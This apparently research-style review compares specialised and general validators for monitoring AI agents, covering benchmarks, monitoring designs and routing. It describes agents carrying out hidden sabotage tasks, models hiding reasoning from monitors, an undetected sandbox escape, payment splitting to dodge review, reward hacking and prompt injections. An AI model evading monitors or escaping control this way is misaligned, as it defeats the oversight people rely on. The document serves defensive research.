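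TRUST instead divides a single model's reasoning into goals, strategies, tactics, steps and operations, and assigns each piece to code, a language model or a human expert, depending mainly on its level and difficulty. In the paper's worked example, a calculus integral, code checks five of the eleven pieces and language models check the other six. The paper names language models fine-tuned for auditing, such as Llama-3-8B-Audit. It assumes that models make errors on about 5% of standard reasoning tasks and that human experts, who get the hardest pieces, are wrong about 30% of the time. The design relies on several experts voting to reduce the human error rate, but a majority of seven such experts would be wrong about 13% of the time even if their errors were independent.

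### What a validator reads

Training can't help a validator find a fault that leaves no trace in its input. In He and Yu's test, the fixed policy rules approved over a third of the unsafe changes, partly because they received only the structured request and not the agent's record of what it had observed.

In a medical example from Huang and colleagues, two models calculate a patient's stroke risk and both reach the correct score of 2. One applies all eight scoring rules properly. The other confuses the patient's age with his weight, skips a rule, merges two others, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test even though the clinical note states it. A validator that checked only the score would pass both models, but if it also checked the reasoning, it could reject the second before its method fails on another patient.

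Giving a validator more to read doesn't always improve it, though. Experiments in three simulated environments covered personal assistance, software engineering and machine-learning engineering. Agents did an assigned task, and in some runs also a secret harmful one. The monitors were general models with instructions, and each saw the agent's actions, its reasoning, or both.

In a fourth design, one model read everything and copied out the suspicious passages, and a second model gave a score based only on those passages and a description of the assigned task. In seven of the eight combinations of monitor and environment, some form of filtering worked better than giving the monitor everything. But monitors that saw only actions, with all the reasoning removed, came last in five of the eight combinations and never came first.

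This is probably because the agents often wrote openly about the secret task as though it were part of the job. Monitors that read all of this tended to treat the task as the user's request, even though their input also included the user's actual instructions. The second model, given only a few excerpts, could better detect the mismatch. In the coding environment, with the small model GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, the two-stage design caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method at a false-positive rate of 1%. Using the larger GPT-4.1 for the second stage increased the gain to 31.5 points and cost only modestly more, because the excerpts are short.

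The two-stage design did less well in the personal-assistance environment, where the first model sometimes accepted the agent's excuses and left out the most incriminating passages. The trajectories were also fairly short, at up to 40,000 tokens, and most came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Still, filtering helped smaller monitors more than larger ones, so it may also help small specialised validators. For the purchasing agent, a first model could extract every passage about who approved a payment, and the finance validator could then compare them with the company's approval records.

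Reading an agent's reasoning helps only if the agent writes down the reasoning that matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models before release, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

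A Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

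OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly reports that models that are better at predicting text before any further training can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect indicators, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

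Reading only a model's actions would be a mistake. AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

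A company that gives reasoning text to one validator and tool calls to another should therefore not assume that either validator can catch what the other misses. Some evidence comes from outside the agent, such as a bank's payment record, which will show a duplicate payment whether or not the agent wrote down why it paid twice.

### Task: one kind of fault

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. Each requires different evidence. To find a mistake, a validator needs a way to establish the right answer. To find an unauthorised action, it needs information about what the agent was allowed to do. An unsanctioned strategy, such as splitting payments, may be visible only across many steps.

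*Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks school textbooks in two tracks, one for factual and technical errors and one for grammar. In the first track, a factual checker extracts claims and tests them, using web searches for subjects such as history, while a technical checker looks for faults in code, definitions and concepts. A judge model then tries to remove false alarms. Grammar findings skip the judge and go to a human reviewer. The checkers are all general models given instructions, and the books were written by people, so this is evidence about checking documents rather than about using separately trained validators to audit AI agents.

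On a 283-page computer science textbook, the technical checker reported 56 possible errors. A subject expert confirmed 35 of them (62.5%), called 13 debatable and rejected 8. Accuracy varied widely by task. All 18 findings about code syntax were correct, but only 8 of the 18 findings about contradictions were, so a company could reasonably trust the checker on syntax and have a person review its claims about contradictions. The checker's stated confidence was only a weak indicator of whether a finding was correct.

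Nobody counted the errors that the checker missed, so the study gives no detection rate. It also provides little evidence about the value of specialised instructions. Cristescu and colleagues had written a detailed list of eight kinds of error for computer science books, but the run that the expert checked used instructions meant for any subject. A second run, on a history and social sciences book, produced 72 findings that no expert has validated.

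The system can read each page either as an image or as extracted text. Text extraction is cheaper, but it sometimes corrupted accented Romanian letters, and the checkers then reported the corruption as an error in the book. A purchasing validator that reads scanned invoices could similarly mistake a misread digit for a wrong price, and would need the original image to tell the two apart.

### Separate or overlapping remits

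When each validator covers a separate area, only one checks each case, which takes little compute and makes it clear which validator is responsible for a miss. When areas overlap, several validators check the same case, so one may catch an error that another misses, but together they raise more false alarms.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 payments are faulty. Suppose the validator responsible for a payment catches 80% of faults, while two others, working outside their specialities, would each catch 30%. All three wrongly flag 2% of harmless payments, and their errors are independent. If only the responsible validator reads each payment, it catches 16 faults and raises about 20 false alarms. If all three read every payment and any of them can flag it, they catch about 18 faults and raise about 58 false alarms.

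Catching the two extra faults produced 38 more false alarms, which would be worthwhile for large payments but probably not for small ones. He and Yu use similar reasoning in their design, which expands panels from two members to seven as the consequences become more serious. Validators that overlap also need a rule for disagreements, such as the veto in this design. In He and Yu's test, vetoes cut unsafe approvals from 3.7% to 0.3%, while rejections of safe changes rose only from 2.6% to 3.1%.

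TRUST also limits what each auditor checks, but does so to prevent any one auditor from seeing a developer's complete reasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may therefore miss errors that span several pieces of the reasoning, a problem discussed in a later section.

### What a written scope should state

Someone has to write down what a validator should look for, whether it is prompted or trained. In the textbook system, a subject expert specifies the kinds of error, with examples, and the conventions that the checker must not flag, such as counting from 1, which is normal in the programming language Pascal but a mistake in C. Cristescu and colleagues identify a badly specified list as the main source of false alarms. Their instructions also set the answer format and require an empty list when the checker finds no clear error, to discourage it from inventing one.

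For an agent, the scope should also cover access to data, missing evidence and authority. The table gives an invented example for the unauthorised-payment validator.

| Part of the scope | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | A payment, or a step towards one, that goes beyond what an authorised employee approved |
| Examples | Paying for undelivered goods, splitting a payment to avoid a limit, paying twice after a time-out |
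| Not a fault | Part payments that the contract allows, rounding differences below £1 |
| Reads | Orders, receipts, invoices, supplier notes, approval records, payment scripts, tool calls |
| Does not count as approval | Anything written by a supplier or by the agent itself |
| Missing evidence | Answer "cannot tell" and send the case to a person |
| Authority | Can block payments above £500, otherwise raises a flag |
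| Left to other validators | Leaks in emails, false claims in reports |

The definition of the fault doesn't mention intent or deception, so this validator, unlike Gleipnir, would flag the script that pays twice by accident. The entry on approvals directly covers the supplier's note.

The entry on missing evidence also needs testing. He and Yu wrote 40 scenarios that deliberately left out necessary information, such as whether the programs that use a password had received the new one. A cautious validator should reject the changes proposed in these scenarios or ask for help, but the main safety results exclude these scenarios.

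## Do specialised validators catch more than one general monitor?

Using specialised validators is worthwhile only if each one catches more faults in its own area than one general monitor would, or catches as many faster or more cheaply. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Most of the evidence comes from content filters and from answer checkers, which compare an answer with a known solution, and little comes from agents.

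### The "bitter lesson" of 2025

General models clearly outperformed specialised filters on BELLS, a benchmark from July 2025. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five filters on the market and six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The general models got no extra training, only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless. The test set had 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones, some written in code such as base64 and others placed inside a fictional story.

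All six general models scored higher than all five filters on the benchmark's combined measure. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The weakest general model scored 0.825 and the best filter, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, a gap well within the margin of error. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse depends mainly on general ability, and much less on handcrafted rules or special training. They called this a "bitter lesson", after the idea in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones.

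Some filters had large gaps. LLM Guard flagged about 80% of the disguised prompts, but none of the plain ones in nine of the eleven harm categories. (The paper's main table swaps the headings for disguised and plain prompts, but its text and category breakdown support this reading.) The filter apparently flagged prompts for resembling known attacks, not for their harmful content.

This is weaker evidence against specialised validators than it seems. NeMo was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so it was another general monitor, built on an older model. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, another of the filters, are designed to detect attacks, but BELLS also scored them on plain harmful requests. Mariaccia and colleagues did this deliberately because they see misuse detection as one general ability rather than a collection of separate jobs. Their result is a good reason not to rely on one narrow filter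 for everything, but we can learn little from it about how well a specialist does its own job.

The general models also did worse than the specialised filters on harmful prompts in a category called "expert advice". GPT-4 flagged 30% of them and DeepSeek V3 flagged 3%, while Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, flagged 43% and Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 47%. One possible reason is that the short instruction didn't include a policy on which kinds of advice to count as harmful.

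### Newer filters, each on its own job

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a follow-up published in June 2026 and since revised, compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost. This time, the team tested almost every specialised filter only on the job it was built for. The general models again got one short instruction, to answer 1 if the text was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. The table shows some of the leading systems.

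| Job | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Harmful replies | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Harmful replies | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Disguised requests | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
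| Disguised requests | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Planted instructions | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Planted instructions | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Planted instructions | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% |

The first two jobs are ordinary content moderation. On these, the team found no statistically significant difference between the best specialists and the best general models, though this doesn't prove that they are equally good. The typical specialist was about five times faster than the typical general model. Part of that gap comes from network delay, because many of the specialists ran on the team's own hardware. Among systems reached over the internet, specialists were still about three times faster.

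Which type is cheaper depends on the traffic. Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b. In large batches, its cost fell to 0.4 cents. A company that audits thousands of finished agent runs overnight could use batches, but a validator that has to approve each payment before it goes out might not be able to.

The differences within each type are much larger than the difference between the best specialised validator and the best general one. Google's specialised ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18% of harmful requests, and the general Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 65%. Results also depend on settings and instructions. Qwen3Guard's detection rate is 94.9% if its "controversial" label counts as a flag, and 82.3% if it doesn't. Among the general models, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but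 lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. A buyer who chose by type alone, without testing particular systems and instructions, could easily end up with the worse validator.

General models did better on disguised requests. Their median false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the five specialised detectors, and their median detection rate was higher on three of the four test sets. The false positives were harmless requests written in a form that people use for attacks, such as an elaborate role-play that ends in an innocent question. Waibl and colleagues label these requests as harmless because they judge a request by what the user wants. A company that wants to block every attempt at disguise would count many of them as correct flags. The labelling makes sense for the purchasing agent, though, because a supplier might write "URGENT, override the normal process" just to change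 a delivery time, and a validator that reacts to the tone would hold up harmless work.

The results also count against a simple version of the bitter lesson, because newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more. For example, GPT-5.4 had a lower false-positive rate than GPT-5.2 (12.5% compared with 15.9%), but also a lower detection rate (86.4% compared with 90.5%).

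### Planted instructions and the question the model was asked

PIGuard's 23-point lead over the best general model on planted instructions looks like the strongest result for specialisation in BELLS-O, but it also has the most serious caveat, which the team points out. The general models had to say whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained a planted instruction. An instruction to ignore the original task and write a poem is a prompt injection, but it isn't harmful in itself. A general model that labels it harmless has answered its question correctly but is scored as missing the injection.

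The results on each test set fit this explanation. One of the two sets, from the company deepset, contains many injections that ask for something fairly harmless. PIGuard caught 85% of them, and no general model caught more than 50%. On the other set, PIGuard caught 99% and GPT-5.2 caught 96%. Only two of the dedicated detectors beat the best general models over the two sets. The other three averaged only 55% to 63%.

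*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests general models with instructions as monitors, and its results suggest how much those instructions can matter. One set came from earlier work on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. With these instructions, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks but only 0.52 on injections, which is close to chance. With instructions to focus on what the agent did, the same model, with unchanged weights, scored 0.985 on injections, and its score on decomposition attacks fell by only 0.008.

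This makes it hard to attribute a large part of the gap between PIGuard and the general models in BELLS-O to specialised training. It doesn't show that the general models would have caught up, because the test material was different. It also shows that instructions alone can make a general monitor too specialised. A company that writes its monitor's prompt around a past incident may make the monitor worse at detecting other problems without noticing.

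### Answer checkers: stricter or more tolerant

Answer checkers usually have an easier job than auditors because they see the reference answer, which also makes them easier to compare. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 3,989 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, had a model answer them at length, and had experts label each answer right or wrong. Each checker then received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. In some tests it could write only a few tokens, enough for a verdict, and in others it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens.

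| Checker | Type | Room to reason | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Correct maths answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | Specialised | No | 90.0% | 85.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | No | 83.5% | 93.7% | 92.0% |
| xVerify-9B-C | Specialised | Yes | 90.9% | 88.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | General | Yes | 91.1% | 93.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | General | Yes | 84.7% | 90.3% | 70.7% |

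The first two checkers are nearly the same size. The specialised one is more accurate overall, but it rejects almost half of the correct answers in mathematics, where the same result can take many forms. Li and colleagues call the share of correct answers accepted "recall". For a validator that looks for faults, a rejected correct answer is a false positive. The accuracy, recall and mix of right and wrong answers imply that the specialised checker caught roughly 94% of wrong answers and the general one roughly 75%. The specialised checker therefore caught more faults but also produced many more false positives. Part of the difference could come from a stricter threshold, and because the checkers gave yes-or-no verdicts, we can't tell from the study how much is due to strictness and how much to skill.

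When the models could reason, the general Qwen3-14B slightly overtook the best specialist, but the larger Qwen3-32B was over six points less accurate. More reasoning might also have improved the general models' results in BELLS-O, though it would have made them even slower. Waibl and colleagues had turned reasoning off or to its minimum to keep those models fast and cheap.

Li and colleagues recommend using a general model as a coarse first filter and a specialist as a strict second one. The general model would remove some wrong answers that the specialist accepts. But if an answer has to pass both, the combination would still reject the correct maths answers that the specialist rejects. A company with that problem would need a rule for appeals, such as having the general model reconsider whatever the specialist rejects.

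Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, report a much larger advantage for training. They trained answer checkers of three sizes and compared them with general models on their own benchmark, requiring every model to give its verdict directly. The table shows F1 scores, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right and R is the share of actual positives it finds, so a high score requires both to be high.

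| Checker | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 30.0 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 36.6 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4.1, general | 42.0 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 75.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, general | 54.7 | 76.6 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| xVerify-8B-I, specialised | 42.6 | 78.9 | 85.1 | 74.9 | 70.4 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 71.0 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
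| CompassVerifier-7B | 74.8 | 87.7 | 92.6 | 78.5 | 83.4 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 80.8 | 90.3 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 87.7 |

With model size held at 7 billion parameters, training about doubled the average score. Most of the gain came from ordinary training on labelled examples, which alone raised the score to 79.8. Extra examples of equivalent formulas and typical checking errors added the remaining 3.6 points.

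The comparison with Qwen2.5 isn't entirely fair, though. To build the benchmark, Liu and colleagues first had three Qwen2.5 models judge each answer and threw out the cases on which all three agreed, which left the cases that are hard for Qwen2.5. On another group's benchmark, also called VerifyBench, the 7B checker scored 79.0 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.8, both with Liu and colleagues' prompt. With that benchmark's own prompt, the scores were 73.3 and 45.0, a smaller but still large gap.

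CompassVerifier specialises in one task, checking answers, but it covers all four subjects with one set of weights. The study therefore supports training a validator for one kind of checking, but it doesn't show whether separate validators for subjects such as mathematics and science would work better, because the team didn't train separate versions to compare.

### A test of legal expertise

*Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) looks at training in a professional domain, using five sets of multiple-choice law questions. For each question, a language model wrote up to 16 answers with reasoning, a verifier scored them, and the answer with the highest score was chosen. The simplest alternative was a majority vote among the same answers, without a verifier.

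The Thomson Reuters researchers trained two verifiers of their own on a mix of general and legal data. The 8B-parameter verifier did about as well as a general verifier of the same size. The 70B verifier did clearly better, and the paper concludes that specialisation helps most at large scale. But the largest general verifier of the same kind in the study had only 27B parameters, so the 70B verifier's advantage could come from its size, its legal training or both.

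Even the 70B verifier added little to a majority vote. It improved accuracy by 4.5% in relative terms when a 3B model wrote the answers, and by 1.2% when a 70B model did. Nearly all of the 1.2% gain came from one set of questions with 32 possible answers each, where a vote splits too many ways to be useful. On the other four sets, the verifier's effect ranged from a 2.1% loss to a 0.6% gain.

Two verifiers that score reasoning step by step are more closely matched in size. VersaPRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in several subjects including law, consistently beat a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained only on mathematics. This suggests that training in one domain carries over poorly to others. It doesn't show that a law specialist would beat VersaPRM, which is itself fairly general.

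Choosing the best of 16 answers is also different from auditing, because the verifier only has to rank one good answer above the rest. It never has to judge whether an answer is good enough to use. The company needs that judgment for contracts that a purchasing agent drafts.

### Evidence from agents

The studies of agents mostly compare general monitors with each other. *No One Monitor Fits All*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested five monitoring strategies with five models on two types of agent task. In direct monitoring, one model reads the trajectory and gives a verdict. Other strategies let the monitor question the agent or have models debate the case before a judge.

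No strategy was best in every case. GPT-5 did well with direct monitoring alone. GPT-4o's score rose by 0.31 AUROC when it judged a "blind" debate, in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the trajectory. The small GPT-4o-mini gained less from any strategy. Blind debate did best on average across all models. On tasks with reward hacking, the agent's reasoning could mislead a judge that read it, consistent with evidence that filtering a monitor's input often helps.

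These results suggest that the performance of one general monitor depends on how it is used. A specialised validator could beat GPT-4o reading the trajectory directly but lose to GPT-4o judging a debate. A gain of 0.31 is far larger than most differences between specialised and general systems in the other studies. A debate also needs several model calls per case, so a fair comparison would give the specialised validators the same budget.

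The study didn't include any trained validators. Gleipnir, a single trained validator, matched the strongest reasoning monitor that Ferrao and Kumar compared it with. That result is evidence for training validators, but not evidence that dividing the work among specialists helps.

### Stable categories and unfamiliar inputs

Waibl and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. A specialist can learn stable categories, such as those in content moderation, and apply them quickly, but a general model's broader understanding of text helps more when attackers keep changing the form of the input. The researchers note that planted instructions are an exception.

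Several results support this. In one kind of disguise, the harmful question comes at the end of a list of innocent questions and answers. General models caught a median of 92% of these, and PIGuard caught 6%. But on a public collection of jailbreaks that real users had written, the dedicated detectors caught a median of 92% and the general models only 73%. The collection dates from 2024, so the detectors may well have learned its patterns in training. (Waibl and colleagues used no harmless prompts from this collection, so it doesn't show how many false alarms came with those detections.)

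*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports an even larger drop. Qwen3Guard 8B, the filter that leads on harmful requests in BELLS-O, caught 91.0% of harmful prompts from public benchmarks. It scored 33.8% on 145 new prompts that hid the request behind a professional-sounding purpose. All the trained filters in the study did much worse on the new prompts.

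Specialists handle familiar harms badly when they appear in an unfamiliar form, but new wording alone probably isn't the problem. BELLS-O includes direct harmful requests, some from existing datasets and some that the team wrote by hand. The specialist Qwen3Guard caught 98% of the existing requests and 91% of the new ones. The general model gpt-oss-120b dropped slightly more, from 98% to 89%.

Trained validators can also fail when their instructions are unfamiliar. When Liu and colleagues replaced the usual prompts with another benchmark's prompt, the xVerify checkers and a trained checker from Tencent stopped giving usable verdicts. CompassVerifier kept working, with slightly lower accuracy. It had been trained on many rewritten versions of the prompts, which suggests that developers can reduce this weakness by varying the prompts used in training.

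Training can also make a validator worse outside its area. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) fine-tuned one general model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on different kinds of misbehaviour. The model improved mainly on the kind it had trained on and often got worse on others. Even after training on the full training set, it missed 70% of cases of specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose), which the training set didn't include. It had missed 49% before any training. A slightly larger model showed the same pattern. Another version, trained on examples of sycophancy and bias, missed few cases of almost any kind, but only because it wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless cases.

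The explanation holds up fairly well, but "specialist" and "general" may be the wrong labels. The general monitor with instructions about decomposition attacks also failed on unfamiliar inputs, and CompassVerifier did well on some. Success seems to depend on whether the training data or the instructions cover the case. For the purchasing agent, a payment sent twice after a time-out takes much the same form each time, so a trained validator can learn to catch it. A supplier can invent any number of reasons for paying in full, and the evidence favours a capable general model for catching these, provided that it is instructed to check for the right thing.

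### The comparison that nobody has run

None of these studies shows whether several specialised validators catch more faults in agents' work than one general monitor. BELLS-O leaves out agents, long conversations and borderline cases, and most of its prompts are short and in English. The answer checkers have a reference answer, which an auditor of agents rarely has. *No One Monitor Fits All* and the misuse benchmark come closer to agents' real work, but their monitors are prompted general models.

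Most of the comparisons also change several things at once. Qwen3Guard has 8 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion, and they differ in training data, instructions and answer format as well as in specialisation. A tie between them means that a small specialist can replace a much larger general model, but it doesn't show how a model as large as gpt-oss-120b would perform if it were trained for the same job.

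BELLS-O includes a closer comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a version trained for content moderation. The trained version caught 89% of harmful requests and the original caught 62%. But the original gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the prompts, and BELLS-O left those out of its score, so the two percentages cover different sets of prompts. Like the 7B comparison in CompassVerifier, this one compares a model trained for the job with one that was not, so it shows the effect of training rather than the effect of dividing the job among several validators. Measuring the effect of dividing the job would require comparing a set of narrow validators with a single validator trained on everything.

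*AutoMonitor-Bench* comes closest to testing this, because it holds the base model fixed and varies the training data. But it evaluates each narrow model separately and doesn't combine them into one system with overall detection and false-positive rates.

A proper test could start with one base model and a large set of agent trajectories covering, say, five kinds of fault. Researchers would then use these to build three systems.

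| System | Training | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| General monitor | None | All five kinds of fault |
| Single trained validator | All the trajectories | All five kinds of fault |
| Five specialised validators | Each on one kind of fault, with harmless runs for contrast | One kind of fault each |

Comparing the first two systems would show the effect of training, and comparing the last two would show the effect of specialisation. All three should see the same parts of each trajectory and answer in the same format, because the format alone can change the score considerably. The researchers would also need to try several instructions for the general monitor, or they could repeat the problem that BELLS-O had with planted instructions.

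A fair comparison holds the specialised validators, taken together, to the same false positive rate as the general monitor. If five validators each wrongly flag 1% of harmless runs, and their errors are independent, together they flag 4.9%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each validator can flag only about 0.2%, so it needs a higher threshold and misses more faults. A study that compared each specialist with the general monitor at 1% would not count those extra missed faults.

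The two setups should also use equal computing power. Five validators that read every run use about five times as much as one of the same size, and the company could use that computing power to run a larger model instead. For models the size of Gleipnir's, the choice would be between one validator with 27 billion parameters and six or seven with 4 billion each. A router could instead send each run only to the validator responsible for it, but the result would then also depend on how well the router works. The researchers could first assign the runs by their true labels, to see how much specialisation could help with perfect routing, and then repeat the test with a real router.

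Finally, the test should include a sixth kind of fault that does not appear in any model's training data or instructions. If the explanation about stable categories is right, the specialised validators should do best on the five familiar kinds and the untrained general monitor should do best on the sixth.

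## How is each case sent to the right validator, and when does that help?

A company with several specialised validators can have all of them read every case, or it can use a router, a rule or model that decides which validators read each case. Calling every validator is simpler, and no case can be misrouted, but it costs more, can take longer and raises more false alarms.

### The cost of calling every validator

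Suppose the company has ten validators, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. If their errors are independent and any one of them can raise a flag, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, of harmless cases. For the 980 harmless payments in the earlier example, that means about 94 false alarms instead of about 10. Even if the validators caught all 20 faulty payments, only about one flag in six would be correct. Higher thresholds would lower the combined rate, but the validators would miss more faults. A router that sends each payment to one validator keeps the rate at about 1% without changing the thresholds.

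Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. That system already uses a kind of routing. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, and only suspicious activity goes on to automated investigators, which use more computing power.

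When validators have to approve actions in advance, running all ten at the same time means the agent waits only as long as the slowest one takes, but the company still pays for all ten.

Routing can save less than you would expect from the number of skipped calls, because validators often reread the same trajectory as it grows. Ferrao and Kumar found that Gleipnir 27B checked every action 3.7 times as fast when the server kept what it had computed for earlier steps. Switching validators partway through a run loses part of this saving, because the new validator has to read the trajectory from the start.

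### Fixed rules

The simplest router is a fixed rule that picks a validator using information available before any validator runs, such as the file type, the tool the agent is calling or the payment amount.

The action reviewers in Claude Code and Codex depend on such rules. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex calls its reviewer when the agent tries to run a command outside the sandbox, make a blocked network request, edit files outside the permitted folders or open a new website in the browser.

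Claude Code's auto mode also sends different types of data to different checkers. According to Anthropic, a probe scans web pages, files and other tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them, while the reviewer judges the agent's proposed actions. When the agent delegates work to a second agent, the reviewer checks the task at the handover, because inside the second agent's session the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user.

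Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and an auditor can read them, but a rule that is too broad lets dangerous actions skip the validator. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run any code. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules that broad. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to write narrow exceptions for routine commands instead of teaching the reviewer to approve a constant stream of them.

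An agent can also avoid review by taking only actions that the rule leaves unchecked. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. In their tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's instructions and 99.3% of those that followed planted instructions. These rates cover only actions that reach the reviewer. If the purchasing company sends only payments above £500 to a validator, an agent that splits a £900 payment in two avoids both the validator and the manager.

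These results show only how well fixed rules work in front of a general monitor. Neither company has published a comparison with several specialised validators behind the same rules.

### A trained classifier

Because a trained classifier reads the case itself, it can recognise that a supplier's note is about a contract dispute or that a script handles passwords, which a fixed rule can't easily do.

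Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, RouteGuard, in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They trained five small specialist models, one each for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router is a language model that outputs a list of the relevant specialists for each case, such as "agent, cyber". If the list is empty, the system labels the case safe without running any specialist. Otherwise, each listed specialist identifies any violations, and the system combines their answers.

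Most of the test data comes from content moderation, but some of it consists of agent trajectories. The table shows how well each system identified which of 15 kinds of violation an unsafe case contained. The scores are F1 averaged over the 15 kinds, so rare kinds count as much as common ones. The new sources are two datasets that Mo and colleagues kept out of training.

| System | Familiar sources | New sources |
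|---|---|---|
| Single guard, Qwen3Guard-8B | 70.5 | 19.2 |
| Single guard, LlamaGuard3-8B | 68.8 | 28.9 |
| Five specialists, trained 8B router | 71.0 | 30.4 |
| Five specialists, GraphRouter | 58.7 | 23.8 |
| Five specialists, nearest-neighbour router | 48.6 | 17.0 |

The last three rows use the same specialists, so the differences between them come entirely from the router. The specialists slightly outperform the best single guard when the router is good, but do much worse than a single guard on familiar sources when it is poor. On the simpler task of classifying cases as safe or unsafe, the best routed system and the best single guard both scored about 89% on familiar sources.

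Some specialists did very well in their own areas. The agent-safety specialist, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 94.4 on the violations it covers, compared with 83.1 for a single guard with 8 billion. But the small specialists scored lower than that guard on social risks and non-violent misconduct, which helps explain why the combined system leads by only half a point. Routing mistakes may also have reduced the lead.

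The best router also has 8 billion parameters and processes every case, so the system saves little computing power compared with a single 8B guard. When the router decides that a case is safe, or that it contains a cybersecurity violation, it has already made much of the judgment that the validators are meant to make.

Routing makes it easier to cover a new kind of fault. The developers train one more specialist, leave the others unchanged and update the router with a 20% sample of data from all areas. In the experiments, this preserved performance on the older areas better than training a single guard on each new area in turn. The developers could instead retrain the single guard on everything at once, which takes more computation but would probably prevent most of the loss in performance on older areas.

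### A cheap validator that passes cases upwards

A cheap validator can act as the router by deciding most cases itself and passing the rest to a more expensive one.

In Claude Code's two-stage checker, the slower second stage reviews only what the fast filter flags. It can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed, which is why Anthropic made the filter err on the side of flagging. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the share that got through rose from 1.8% after the filter to 5.7% after both stages. The second stage takes little extra computation because the two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the server can reuse most of the work from the first.

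The weaker validator could instead send the stronger one the cases it is unsure about, whether or not it would flag them. The stronger validator can then correct misses as well as false alarms, but not the weaker validator's confident mistakes, because it never receives those cases.

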